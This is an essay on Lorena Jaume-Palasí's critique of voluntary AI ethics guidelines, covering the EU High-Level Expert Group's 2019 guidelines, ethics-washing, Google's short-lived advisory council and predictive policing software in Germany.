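# Lorena Jaume-Palasí's critique of AI ethics guidelines

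## Jaume-Palasí and the European ethics guidelines

Lorena Jaume-Palasí is a Spanish legal philosopher who works on automation and the rules that govern it. She criticises governing artificial intelligence (AI) through general ethical principles and voluntary guidelines. She sees digital technology as infrastructure, like a motorway. In her view, it determines who can reach which public services and how, and its effects are collective and beyond any one person's control. She would rather govern AI through law and public institutions, with rules fitted to particular uses.

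AI ethics guidelines are published, legally non-binding principles for building and using AI. In June 2018, the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the High-Level Expert Group (HLEG), which wrote the EU's guidelines, published on 8 April 2019. Jaume-Palasí sat on the panel in its first months, and the evidence suggests she left before it finished the guidelines.

### Her work

Jaume-Palasí came to AI from the philosophy of law. In CIDOB's *Conversación con Lorena Jaume Palasí* (2021), an interview for the yearbook of a Barcelona research centre on international affairs, she traces European law-making and algorithmic thinking to a common origin. Both rely on large universal categories, which she thinks cannot capture the complexity of a human being. She adds that laws are not neutral and science is not objective. So her preference for law over ethics codes does not rest on a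 belief that legislators are impartial.

Jaume-Palasí is one of four founders of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, in which algorithms make or support decisions, for example in credit scoring or planning police patrols. AlgorithmWatch lists the other founders as Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig. She was the organisation's executive director for a time, according to her RightsCon conference biography. In 2018 she received the Theodor Heuss Medal, a German civic award, for AlgorithmWatch's contribution to a more nuanced view of algorithms.

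The Ethical Tech Society was founded shortly after AlgorithmWatch and is also a non-profit. It studies what automation and digitisation mean for society. Jaume-Palasí co-founded it, according to Revista IDEES's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*. She published the article *Why we are failing to understand the societal impact of artificial intelligence* (2019) in the journal *Social Research*.

In 2017, the Spanish government also appointed her to its advisory council on AI and big data. English biographies translate the council's name in several ways. The re:publica profile *Lorena Jaume-Palasí* uses "High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Data Policy", which is very close to the name of the EU panel, but the two bodies are separate. According to the same profile, she testified several times before the European Parliament and the Commission, and ran the secretariat of the German section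 of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations discussion forum on internet policy.

### Guidelines, ethics boards and ethics-washing

Between about 2016 and 2019, companies, governments, professional bodies and research institutes issued many AI ethics guidelines. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Five principles kept recurring: transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed on what each principle meant, whom it addressed and how to put it into practice.

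Some organisations went further and set up an ethics board, a panel that advises a company, research body or government on the ethics of its technology, usually without power to stop a project. Google (2019) announced one, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to supplement its AI Principles, the company's charter for its own research and products. Google chose the members and described the council's job as considering "complex challenges" and offering a range of perspectives to inform the company's work, with no mention of a veto.

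Public bodies also have boards. Cyber Valley, an AI research cluster in south-western Germany, has had a Public Advisory Board since 2019. According to Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board*, the board's main task is to discuss and evaluate research proposals from the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen and a Max Planck Institute. Its remit covers projects supported by the cluster's research fund, according to Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board publishes mission statement*. This arrangement is stronger than Google's in two respects. Baden-Württemberg's science minister appointed the members, so Cyber Valley did not pick its own reviewers, and the board looks at actual proposals instead of general challenges. But its formal task is still to advise, express concerns and take part in discussions.

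Critics of ethics guidelines and boards often speak of ethics-washing, which means using talk of ethics to look responsible or to delay binding rules, without changing conduct. The term implies intent, so a company that sincerely adopts a useless list of principles is not ethics-washing in this sense.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger applied the phrase "ethics washing" to the EU guidelines in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published the week they appeared, although he had served on the group that wrote them. In the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. He dismissed their guiding idea, "trustworthy AI", as conceptual nonsense, arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Metzinger's opinions are not evidence of what Jaume-Palasí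 thinks.

### The High-Level Expert Group

The Commission opened a call for applications to the group on 9 March 2018 (European Commission, 2018). It received about 500 applications and chose 52 members, 30 men and 22 women, from civil society, science and industry. It asked them to write two documents, the ethics guidelines and a set of recommendations on policy and investment.

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record that Khalil Rouhana, the Commission official who opened the meeting, presented an AI strategy with three pillars: raising Europe's technological capacity and its uptake of AI, preparing for social and economic change, and securing an ethical and legal framework. Rouhana also told members that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in investment and had to catch up. Ethics was therefore part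 of an industrial strategy from the first day. That does not make the guidelines insincere, but it helps explain why they repeatedly present trust as a condition for people to take up AI.

Members then split into four smaller groups to rank themes for the guidelines. They agreed strongly that AI must not override existing fundamental rights. They also agreed that the guidelines should concentrate on what was unique to AI, without repeating those rights or what the EU's data protection regulation already covered. This was a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it also made the technology itself the subject of the document, rather than a particular use such as scoring loan applicants. Jaume-Palasí questioned that framing in 2021, when she told CIDOB that it is very unrealistic to think one can regulate social conflicts simply by regulating the technological processes that generate them.

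Someone at the meeting also asked for a legal framework to protect consumers, developed in parallel with the ethical one, and the Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections. Others said that ethical and legal structures had to go together. The minutes do not attribute any of these remarks to a named member.

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published the first draft of its guidelines, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. The draft began with fundamental rights and five principles: do good, do no harm, respect human autonomy, be just, and be explicable. It derived ten requirements for AI systems from these, then turned the requirements into a list of questions organisations could use to assess themselves. The group also planned a mechanism for organisations to endorse the guidelines voluntarily.

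The guidelines state that they are not legally binding and are meant neither to replace regulation nor to deter it, and that European rules already apply to AI. They also acknowledge that a system recommending songs raises different problems from one recommending a critical medical treatment, and that AI's dependence on context calls for a "tailored approach". The group had therefore already accepted that one list cannot fit every use. The remaining dispute is over whether a general list is a good place to start, and whether anyone then tailors it.

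The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) records that public consultation on the draft closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments. The group presented the final version, summarised in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April. The final version lists three components of trustworthy AI, up from two in the draft. AI should be lawful (respecting all applicable laws and regulations), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values) and robust (both technically and in its social environment). The number of requirements fell from ten to seven. The table matches the seven to the draft's headings by wording.

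| Requirement, April 2019 | What it covers | Headings in the December 2018 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed decisions by people, and human oversight of the system | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy (human oversight) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reproducible results, a fallback plan | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, quality and integrity of data, legitimate access to it | Respect for privacy; data governance |
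| Transparency | Traceability, explanations suited to the person concerned, notice that one is dealing with AI | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, access for people with disabilities, involvement of stakeholders | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to all people, including future generations; sustainability; social impact | None |
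| Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, audits, accessible redress | Accountability |

Most of the change was consolidation. The one new heading, societal and environmental well-being, is also the only one of the seven to name society. Its late addition is telling for a critic whose main concern is the collective effect of technology, though the final text does include it. That text sets no "red lines", or uses ruled out in all circumstances. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* attributes this omission to industry representatives in the group.

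The group left the first component, lawfulness, to existing law and gave guidance on the other two. The drafters assumed that anyone who builds or uses AI complies with fundamental rights and all applicable regulation, and they offered the guidelines as a complement. A company that broke data protection law would still face the data protection authorities, but it would face no penalty for ignoring the requirement on societal well-being if it broke no law in doing so.

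The group then worked to make the requirements easier to use. Organisations tried out the assessment list between June and December 2019, and in July 2020 the group issued a revised version, a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, describes the whole exercise in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* as a continuing journey towards a governance framework. The EU AI Act of 2024 later introduced binding duties specific to AI.

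### Her seat in the group

The Commission selected AlgorithmWatch as an institutional member, and AlgorithmWatch announced in June 2018 that Jaume-Palasí would represent it. The minutes of the first meeting list her among the 44 members who attended, but they do not identify speakers, so they do not show what she argued.

Jaume-Palasí was in all likelihood not a member of the group when it adopted the guidelines. AlgorithmWatch later added a note to its announcement that it had not been a member since October 2018, about two months before the draft and six months before the final text. Jaume-Palasí could have stayed on only if the Commission had appointed her again in another capacity, and there is no sign that it did. The April 2019 guidelines do not list her as a member, and a later speaker biography, NEXT Conference's *Lorena Jaume-Palasí*, calls her a former member. Cyber Valley's *Lorena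 Jaume-Palasi* describes her as head of The Ethical Tech Society and a current member of the EU group, but the profile is undated and is weak evidence against AlgorithmWatch's own account of its membership.

It is unclear why she left. The note on AlgorithmWatch's page gives no reason, and no explanation from Jaume-Palasí has been found. She may have left in protest, given her later views and Metzinger's complaints about the drafting. But she also stopped running AlgorithmWatch at some point, and if that was in the autumn of 2018, she may have left because she no longer represented the organisation. Both explanations are equally plausible, and no document found so far supports either.

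Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, wrote in answer to a parliamentary question that the Commission replaced departing members from a reserve list, where possible with people who had a similar profile (Breton 2022). This may be why the December draft could still describe the group as "the 52 of us". By the end the group had 50 experts: 23 from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public authorities.

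Jaume-Palasí was therefore in the group for at most about four months, all before the first public draft. She cannot be held responsible for the final text, and her criticism of ethics guidelines has to be judged on her arguments, not on first-hand knowledge of how this text was completed.

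## Why she thinks general principles for AI miss the problem

In 2017, a year before the Commission appointed its expert group, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argued in *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* that the ethics of algorithms should begin with people. They thought most work on the subject wrongly began with the software, after researchers noticed that it can reproduce its makers' prejudices. They wanted ethical criteria to be technology-neutral, meaning that a rule addresses what people do and the harm that results, whatever tool they use.

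They were criticizing academic proposals, since the EU guidelines did not yet exist. They objected to principles that address a technology without considering who is using it, on whom and for what, and they hoped to develop better ones.

### The argument from action and context

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Ethics judges action. An action is behaviour that someone controls through intentions and can give reasons for.
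2. Programs perform tasks. They have neither reasons nor the freedom to choose, so they do not act.
3. A rule addressed to a program is therefore a technical restriction, even if its authors call it ethical.
4. Responsibility lies with the people who commission, design, train and use a system, each in proportion to what they can know and control.
5. One algorithm can pick films or aid cancer research, so its risks depend on the data and on the setting in which people use it.
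6. Digital technology changes constantly, while the basic structure of social conflicts has barely changed in human history.
7. Ethical criteria should therefore address human action in its context.

Premise 5 is the strongest objection to general lists, but it shows that they are insufficient rather than useless. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, while a missed tumour can be fatal, so a demand for accuracy or explanation means something different in each case. But some qualities, such as security against tampering, matter in nearly every use. A general list can include these and leave each sector to set the required degree, which is roughly what the EU group meant by its "tailored approach".

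Premise 3 is weaker. A law on car brakes mentions brakes but binds the manufacturer, and data protection law likewise binds the organisation that processes the data. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp say that criteria for data processing are "directed at the programme itself" and give developers no instructions, but a drafter could fix that by rewording them. Even reworded, the criteria would not cover what the organisation may do with the result. A lender could meet every standard of data quality and then use its scores to deny loans to a neighbourhood. This gap is a better objection to the criteria than the claim that they are not really ethics.

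### Programmed ethics, data rules and data bans

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp discuss three approaches that, in their view, make this mistake. One is to program ethics into an algorithm that supervises other algorithms. They object that this assumes both that someone can write moral judgement in a logical language and that the supervisor's programmers have no biases to pass on. The point about bias holds whatever one thinks of machine reasoning, because somebody has to choose the supervisor's standard. But a supervising program can be useful without being a moral agent. For example, a bank could use one to halt lending when rejection rates for two groups diverge, and the bank would still be responsible for its loans.

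The next approach takes its criteria from data protection: collect data only for a stated purpose, collect as little as possible, and be transparent about the processing. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp think this confuses personal data with private data. They value privacy because it lets people think and act independently, and they see control over one's data as only one means to that. In 2021 she went further, telling CIDOB that any procedure that makes users responsible for judging the terms, such as a privacy consent form, is hardly ethical, because nobody can expect them to understand and assess what they are agreeing to. She does not think transparency solves this problem.

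The last approach bans the use of certain data. A rule might stop lenders from combining health records with financial ones, or require landlords to ignore ethnic origin. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp reply that an algorithm's output is only a statement of probability, and that discrimination begins when someone interprets it and acts. They add that the banned data could help to expose discrimination, and give an example they call "somewhat pointed". If a government declared pregnancy a purely private matter to protect women from discrimination, it would have to keep visibly pregnant women out of public view and exclude them from social life. Public debate about pregnancy at work would stop, and nobody could see who was discriminating.

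The example goes too far. A law can forbid employers to consider pregnancy in hiring without requiring anyone to hide it. They also assume that people act more justly the more they know. That may be true of a fair-minded official, but a prejudiced landlord will use the extra information to discriminate. Neither objection undermines their point about detection. Without some record of ethnicity, nobody can check whether a bank turns down one ethnic group more often. A sensible rule would keep that record from the loan officer and give it to an auditor.

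Leaving out data can also produce false conclusions. Jaume-Palasí's 2017 slides, *Technikneutrale Ethik*, include a table of offending rates, apparently invented for illustration.

| District | German residents | German offenders | Rate | Foreign residents | Foreign offenders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 15 | 3.00% | 700 | 10 | 1.43% |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% | 150 | 1 | 0.67% |
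| C | 1,500 | 4 | 0.27% | 100 | 0 | 0.00% |
| D | 7,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 50 | 0 | 0.00% |
| Total | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 1,000 | 11 | 1.10% |

In the table, foreigners offend less than Germans in every district, yet their overall rate is more than three times as high because 70% of them live in district A, where offending is most common, compared with 5% of Germans. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An analyst who left out the district would blame nationality for a difference that comes from where people live. The table supports an argument against data bans, but the slides have headings and no commentary, so it is not certain that she meant it as one.

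### What Church and Turing proved

To support premise 2, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue from mathematical logic that programs cannot act. This is the weakest step in the paper. They write that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that algorithms cannot carry out reasonably complex logical reasoning. They argue that responsible action requires such reasoning, so no algorithm can be responsible.

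First-order logic is a formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations, with symbols for "all" and "some". A formula is valid if it is true whatever its symbols stand for. "If everyone is mortal, Socrates is mortal" is valid, but "Socrates is a person" is not, because the name and the property could stand for something else. Church and Turing independently proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every first-order formula and in finite time, whether it is valid.

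That limit is narrower than it sounds. Kurt Gödel had already proved that every valid first-order formula has a formal proof. A program can generate possible proofs one after another and check each, so it will eventually find a proof of any valid formula. But for some formulas that are not valid, the search never ends, and no general method can determine in every case whether to stop searching.

Their example does not illustrate the theorem. They point out that a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer, can prove neither "Socrates is a person" nor its negation. That is true, but a human logician cannot prove either from logic alone, because neither is valid and whether Socrates was a person is a question of fact. A program can also easily establish that this formula is not valid, so it is not one of the hard cases.

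Church and Turing's theorem does not show that humans do better than machines. It would separate human reasoning from computation only if people could decide the validity of every formula of first-order logic, and nobody has shown that they can. Ethics does not seem to require that ability either, since a caseworker can decide which family should get a flat first without it. AI systems have since proved hard theorems, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so it is no longer possible to maintain that machines are "unable to perform complex logical operations". The theorem does not settle whether a machine that proves theorems also understands reasons in the sense that matters for blame.

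### Responsibility without the logical step

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp also defend premise 2 by arguing that programs lack freedom. They count a being as self-determined only if its behaviour originates in itself, regardless of third parties or external conditions. But a page earlier they apply a less demanding standard to people, writing that no person is ever absolutely autonomous, that society forms the will, and that responsibility comes in degrees. If people can be responsible with limited freedom, it is hard to see why a machine would need unlimited freedom. There may be other good reasons to deny that programs are responsible, but they don't give any in the paper.

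The claim that *only* people can be responsible therefore loses much of its support. The weaker claim that people *are* responsible is enough for making rules, and it still has support from a separate argument. Anyone with an opportunity to influence or control an algorithm has a duty to intervene, they say, much as a bystander has a duty to help at an accident. This duty does not depend on what the machine can do. A bank manager who tells a clerk to refuse every applicant from one district is responsible for that instruction, although the clerk can reason perfectly well, and the same holds if the manager gives the instruction to a very capable program.

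Dividing the responsibility is harder. Their list of those who shape a system includes the designer, the data scientist who trains it, the organisation that uses it and even the person whose clicks a news feed adapts to. Where nobody can foresee how a system will develop, they recommend a rule from decision theory: keep the greatest possible harm to a minimum. People can use that rule to act under uncertainty, but not to settle who is responsible when things go wrong. In a later article for the Catalan journal Revista IDEES, Jaume-Palasí draws on Hannah Arendt's account of the bureaucracy of the Holocaust to describe the danger. She writes that dividing a process into administrative steps left officials accountable only for their own step. AI systems divide processes in a similar way. Saying that people are responsible is of little use in such a case until a law or a contract determines which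 people.

### Harm to groups

Her other main argument is about who gets hurt. In Revista IDEES, Jaume-Palasí argues that algorithms treat customers as members of groups, even when companies describe their services as personalised. The system assigns a person to many categories at once, each shared with other people. The combined profile is detailed enough to seem unique to one person, but many others fit it too, and it may not match any social group that the person would recognise.

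In European law, fundamental rights and data protection belong to individuals. Jaume-Palasí, in *A society is more than the sum of its individuals*, an article for the Goethe-Institut, writes that German law on fundamental rights recognises the trees but not the forest. Anyone who assesses an AI system by asking whose rights it violated may therefore miss collective harm, which is harm to a group or to society that may not appear in any single person's case. She expects AI to cause such harm because she thinks of it as a kind of infrastructure, whose effects are visible only to someone who looks at the whole system.

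She wants to balance individual rights with social values, and she argues that a narrow focus on rights can also be bad for the individual. She compares a pet dog, which eats alone and shares its food with nobody, with vervet monkeys, which eat in order of rank. The dog looks freer if only individual benefits count, but it depends on its owner for everything. In her view, a person's freedom also depends on the structure around them, which a list of individual entitlements leaves out.

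### Burglary forecasts in Germany

Her main example is predictive policing. Police in several German states used PRECOBS, a commercial program that forecasts burglaries. It relies on the idea that professional burglars who succeed at one address often strike again nearby within days. The program needs the type of offence, the method, the time and the place, but no names. Police send extra patrols to the areas it flags. According to Jaume-Palasí, the regional data protection authorities let the police go ahead because software that processes no personal data is outside their remit.

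*Predictive Policing* (2019), an independent article in the German civil rights journal *vorgänge*, supports her on this. It reports that data protection commissioners commonly regarded area forecasts as unproblematic because they used no personal data. State police law still governed what officers could do once they arrived in an area, but no authority was responsible for examining how the software affected a city.

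Jaume-Palasí thinks heavy policing can suggest to residents that their district is dangerous. Those who can afford to leave may do so, leaving the district poorer and with a worse reputation. She also asks whether old crime data over-represent some areas, so that patrols keep returning to them. This worry is greatest for offences that police find by checking people, such as drug possession, and probably smaller for burglary, which victims usually report.

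The best evidence on PRECOBS supports the first part of this account but does not settle the rest. Gerstner and Dohse (2023), in *Predictive Policing als Instrument zur Prävention von Wohnungseinbruchdiebstahl*, evaluated its use around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe from August 2017 to June 2018. For part of that time, they randomly chose which alerts to pass on to local police and which to hold back. Satellite tracking of patrol cars showed that police spent about 100 to 125% more time near the scene after an alert, usually over seven days and within 500 metres. Presence also rose after burglaries without a forwarded alert, but by less. After the researchers controlled for other factors, each forwarded alert was associated with about 0.3 fewer follow-on burglaries. The average without forwarding was about 0.42, so the proportional effect looks large, but fewer than half of all alerts had any follow-on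 burglary.

So police presence did rise sharply. It is unknown whether residents felt less safe or moved away, because the evaluation measured patrols and burglaries, and its four interviews were with police staff. A week of extra patrols seems unlikely to empty a neighbourhood. Repeated alerts in the same streets might have more effect, and the program issued its automatic alerts only in areas already prone to repeat burglaries. The only research Jaume-Palasí mentions is about police at football matches making hooligans more violent, which is weak evidence about patrol cars in a residential street. Her case shows convincingly that nobody was required to check for collective harm, but it does not show that the harm occurred.

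The gap is still there. In *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit*, a report for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Ferris and Lyall (2025) say three German states currently forecast crime hotspots, although they list systems in four. They also point out that the EU AI Act's ban on certain crime predictions applies to predictions of what a person will do. The Commission's non-binding guidelines place location forecasts outside the ban.

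The fitness app Strava is another example of the same gap. The company released an anonymised world map of its users' exercise routes. In parts of Afghanistan, Djibouti and Syria, almost all the users were foreign soldiers, so their bases stood out on the map. Removing the soldiers' names did not protect them as a group. But individual soldiers were also in danger, so the case counts more against using anonymity as a test of safety than against individual rights.

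### The dispute with human rights advocates

Other critics of relying on ethics guidelines focus on human rights. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a staff member on the expert group, responded to the EU guidelines when they came out in April 2019. In *Laying down the law on AI*, it supported the guidelines' aims and wrote that ethics and human rights can reinforce one another, but called the guidelines only a first step. It argued that ethics cannot be enforced, whereas human rights law has developed standards and institutions, and it wanted binding safeguards to make AI "individual-centric".

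Jaume-Palasí agrees with the demand for law but not with its focus on individuals. If the law protects only individuals, making it enforceable will not address the harm done by the burglary software. Access Now was not replying to her and does not discuss this kind of harm, but other writers on policing offer something close to a reply. *Predictive Policing* concedes that an area forecast by itself may intrude less on rights than an officer's hunch or a camera. The problem arises when police apply the forecast to people in the area. In most German states, officers may check identities at officially "dangerous places" without a specific reason, and a forecast can help to justify further measures. Ferris and Lyall similarly treat place-based systems as a threat to individual rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, because people in flagged areas face more checks, searches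 and arrests.

This reply is right about the people whom police stop. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp went too far when they wrote that predictive policing discriminates against no individual because residents can move elsewhere in the city. Being able to leave does not make a discriminatory search acceptable, and she acknowledged in later articles that only some residents can afford to move. Anti-discrimination law also takes more account of groups than she suggests when she calls labour law the exception. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, in housing and education as well as at work.

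Jaume-Palasí has found a real limit of the rights approach, because the reply does not address harm to people whom no officer ever stops. A shopkeeper who loses customers because they avoid a "dangerous" district probably has no right to invoke against the forecast. Equality law also requires a group with a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, and an algorithm's categories may not correspond to one.

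Rights advocates still have a reason to be wary of her alternative. Access Now insists that benefits to society cannot simply justify harm to an individual. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp, writing about communal property, accept that an individual's claims may give way to those of the collective. A police force could use the same reasoning to defend searches that make most residents of a city feel safer. Jaume-Palasí speaks of balancing rights with social values, but neither the 2017 paper nor her later articles give a rule for which should prevail when they conflict.

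## Voluntary guidelines, ethics boards and ethics-washing

Many critics would object to AI ethics guidelines even if the principles were better worded. They say that the guidelines are unenforceable, that the people who write them have no democratic mandate, and that they delay or displace law. Jaume-Palasí has come close to the complaint about mandate, though she aimed it at technology companies rather than expert panels. There is no known text or quotation in which she makes the other two complaints, or comments on the final EU guidelines, ethics boards or ethics-washing. Her public remarks are spread across interviews and talks in three languages, so there may well be more.

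### Her own statements

Her most direct remark came in 2021, when CIDOB asked whether European institutions might damage freedom of expression while trying to protect other rights. She answered that the way to avoid this was to separate the state's responsibilities clearly from those of technology companies. She argued that one cannot criticise these companies for their lack of ethics and also require them to become judges of the new social reality. She called them the agora, or public square, of the 21st century, and wanted governments to regulate them as social infrastructure rather than as another industry. She also warned against handing public tasks to them, citing universities and the government of Bhutan, which run on Google's services.

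Jaume-Palasí was talking about online speech. The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that writes its own AI principles, because the company then decides what counts as fair treatment of people who never chose it as their judge. But she did not make that argument in the interview.

Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp made an earlier version of this argument in their 2017 paper, writing that ethical conflicts "ought to be a subject of societal debate". They also pointed out that rules fit for a government can hardly apply to individual citizens. That distinction is a given in constitutional law, but they found it missing from the debate about automation. A single list of principles for ministries, banks and start-ups also ignores it.

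Jaume-Palasí does accept some principles. In *Las sociedades en la era de la automatización*, she and Peralta propose eight for judging algorithmic systems, taken from European spatial planning, the policy that coordinates roads, power lines and settlement across regions. They include protecting diversity, secure and continuous access to public services, sustainability, and the conditions for social cohesion. These principles are at least as vague as the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. Jaume-Palasí and Peralta prefer them because they assess effects on the structure of a society, and because planning policy already contains them at every level from the town to the continent.

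The article cites two European texts, a planning framework from 1999 and a set of guiding principles from 2000, and neither is legally binding. The principles have force because a town or a state can refuse permission for a road. On this model, a vague, non-binding principle is useful if a public authority with real powers has to apply it. This is probably the fairest reading of her work, and it is more moderate than rejecting guidelines.

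### Codes without penalties

Metzinger thought the EU guidelines were not enough, and told Klöver and Fanta that Europe needs rules that are "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised". A code without penalties could still work if it changed developers' decisions.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios on matters such as collecting user data, code quality and honesty to customers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The instruction had no observable effect on their answers.

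This result suggests that publishing a code is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about AI ethics guidelines in general. The participants answered hypothetical questions and lost nothing by choosing the honest option, and some may already have shared the code's values. They also read the code only once, which is very different from working in a firm that builds it into training, contracts and reviews. With 168 participants, the researchers could also have missed a small effect.

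Björn Lundgren's *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023) answers Luke Munn, who had called AI ethics useless, arguing that its principles are hard to apply, isolated from practice and not backed by penalties. The defence has some merit, since a guideline that cannot stop a determined offender may still help a team that wants to behave well but does not know what to check. If the problem is a lack of penalties, one can add them and keep the guideline.

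Charlotte Stix, who had coordinated the EU expert group's work, concedes in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2021) that ethics principles often fail to reach government policy. Using the EU guidelines as a case study, Stix recommends that drafters first survey the existing landscape, involve many kinds of stakeholder, and supply tools for putting the principles into practice. The expert group had supplied such a tool, its assessment list. These measures make principles easier to follow for organisations that want to follow them, but do little about organisations that don't.

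Consumer law can sometimes supply the penalty that voluntary guidelines lack. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader that advertises its commitment to a code and then breaks it may be misleading consumers, but only if the commitment was firm and verifiable. A lender's promise to test its credit model every year for differences between ethnic groups would probably qualify, while a promise to respect human autonomy would not. The complaint about enforcement is therefore strongest against vague guidelines, and a drafter can hardly make them specific without saying which use they are for, as Jaume-Palasí demands.

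### The deleted "red lines"

The drafting of the EU guidelines shows how much the outcome depends on who takes part. According to Klöver and Fanta, Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, initially had the job of defining the "red lines". They organised several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

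Industry representatives then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association DigitalEurope, had ensured its removal. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The word "non-negotiable" was also removed, and the final text refers instead to concerns, and to tensions between principles that organisations should weigh and document.

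This account comes from members who lost the argument, so it may be unfair about motives, but anyone can check that the words are missing. Academics applied pressure as well as companies. A section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes independent of people or develops consciousness, shrank to a footnote after the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed.

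Metzinger's verdict is more mixed than the phrase "ethics washing made in Europe" suggests. In the passages Haggstrom (2019) quotes, Metzinger calls the legal anchoring of the guidelines in European values excellent and the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable. He thinks the process destroyed the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. He is harsher about its purpose, writing that the talk of trustworthy AI is really about developing future markets, with ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy.

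Jaume-Palasí also wants ethics to start from concrete applications, so the two overlap there. She is not known to have commented on the red lines. Her demand for technology-neutral rules would fit a ban on scoring citizens, which a state can do with or without a computer, better than a ban on automated face recognition, which targets a tool.

Sylvie Delacroix and Ben Wagner think ethics got its bad name in AI governance largely because people confuse it with politics. They compare the "ethics boards fashion" to an older habit of using ethics to gloss over power conflicts. In *From technology to democracy*, Unver (2026) raises the related concern that governance built on AI ethics may favour expert judgement and corporate self-regulation. The red lines support these criticisms, because whether the police may use facial recognition to identify passers-by is a political question, and an unelected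 panel decided how firm Europe's guidelines would be on it.

A defender of the guidelines can reply that they were not binding and left elected legislators free to decide otherwise. Parliaments have lobbyists too, and Jaume-Palasí denies that any legislator is neutral. But members of parliament can lose their seats, and their votes on a law are usually on record, whereas the public learned how the red lines disappeared because members of the group talked to journalists.

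These criticisms do not require giving up on ethics. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) describes a split between academics who would replace ethics with other tools and those who warn against extending criticism of ethics-washing to ethics itself. Van Maanen proposes making data ethics more political, which is close to the society-wide debate that Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp called for.

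### Google's council

Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council nine days after announcing it on 26 March 2019. The council had eight outside members, including Floridi, and was due to meet four times that year. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon declined the seat. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google told the news site Vox on 4 April that the council "can't function as we wanted".

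Google's council never met, so nobody can say whether its advice would have been good. Its weakness was that its members represented no one, so when people objected, there was no accepted way to decide who belonged on the council. An elected body with the same range of opinion would probably have had the same dispute, but Google could not have abolished it.

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) addresses how to tell a serious ethics office from a symbolic one. The power to delay a product would be good evidence that an office is serious.

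### Did the guidelines delay law?

Metzinger accuses companies of deliberate delay. Molavi Vasse'i (2019) makes a related charge in the subtitle of *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, calling the EU text "a procrastination of effective law enforcement".

Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group paused its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time, and that the discussion was still on hold in April 2019. They add that this gave DigitalEurope and its member companies more time without binding rules. It did, but that does not show that DigitalEurope or its members planned the delay.

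The delay was also short, since in June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals with AI. The EU AI Act later prohibited social scoring and restricted police use of live face recognition in public, so two of the red lines came back in some form as law. The Act's preamble refers to the seven requirements of 2019, which supports the view that guidelines can help prepare legislation. Access Now had expected something similar of guidelines based on rights, although it complained that the EU text omitted the legal component entirely. The guidelines clearly did not prevent the Act, though nobody can know whether it would have come sooner without them.

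The German government's Data Ethics Commission is another counterexample. Klöver and Fanta suspected that it might be one more substitute for regulation, but in October 2019 it recommended binding, risk-based rules for algorithmic systems and a ban on the most dangerous ones. An ethics body can therefore push for law as well as delay it. The complaint about delay is more plausible for company codes that no government plans to follow up.

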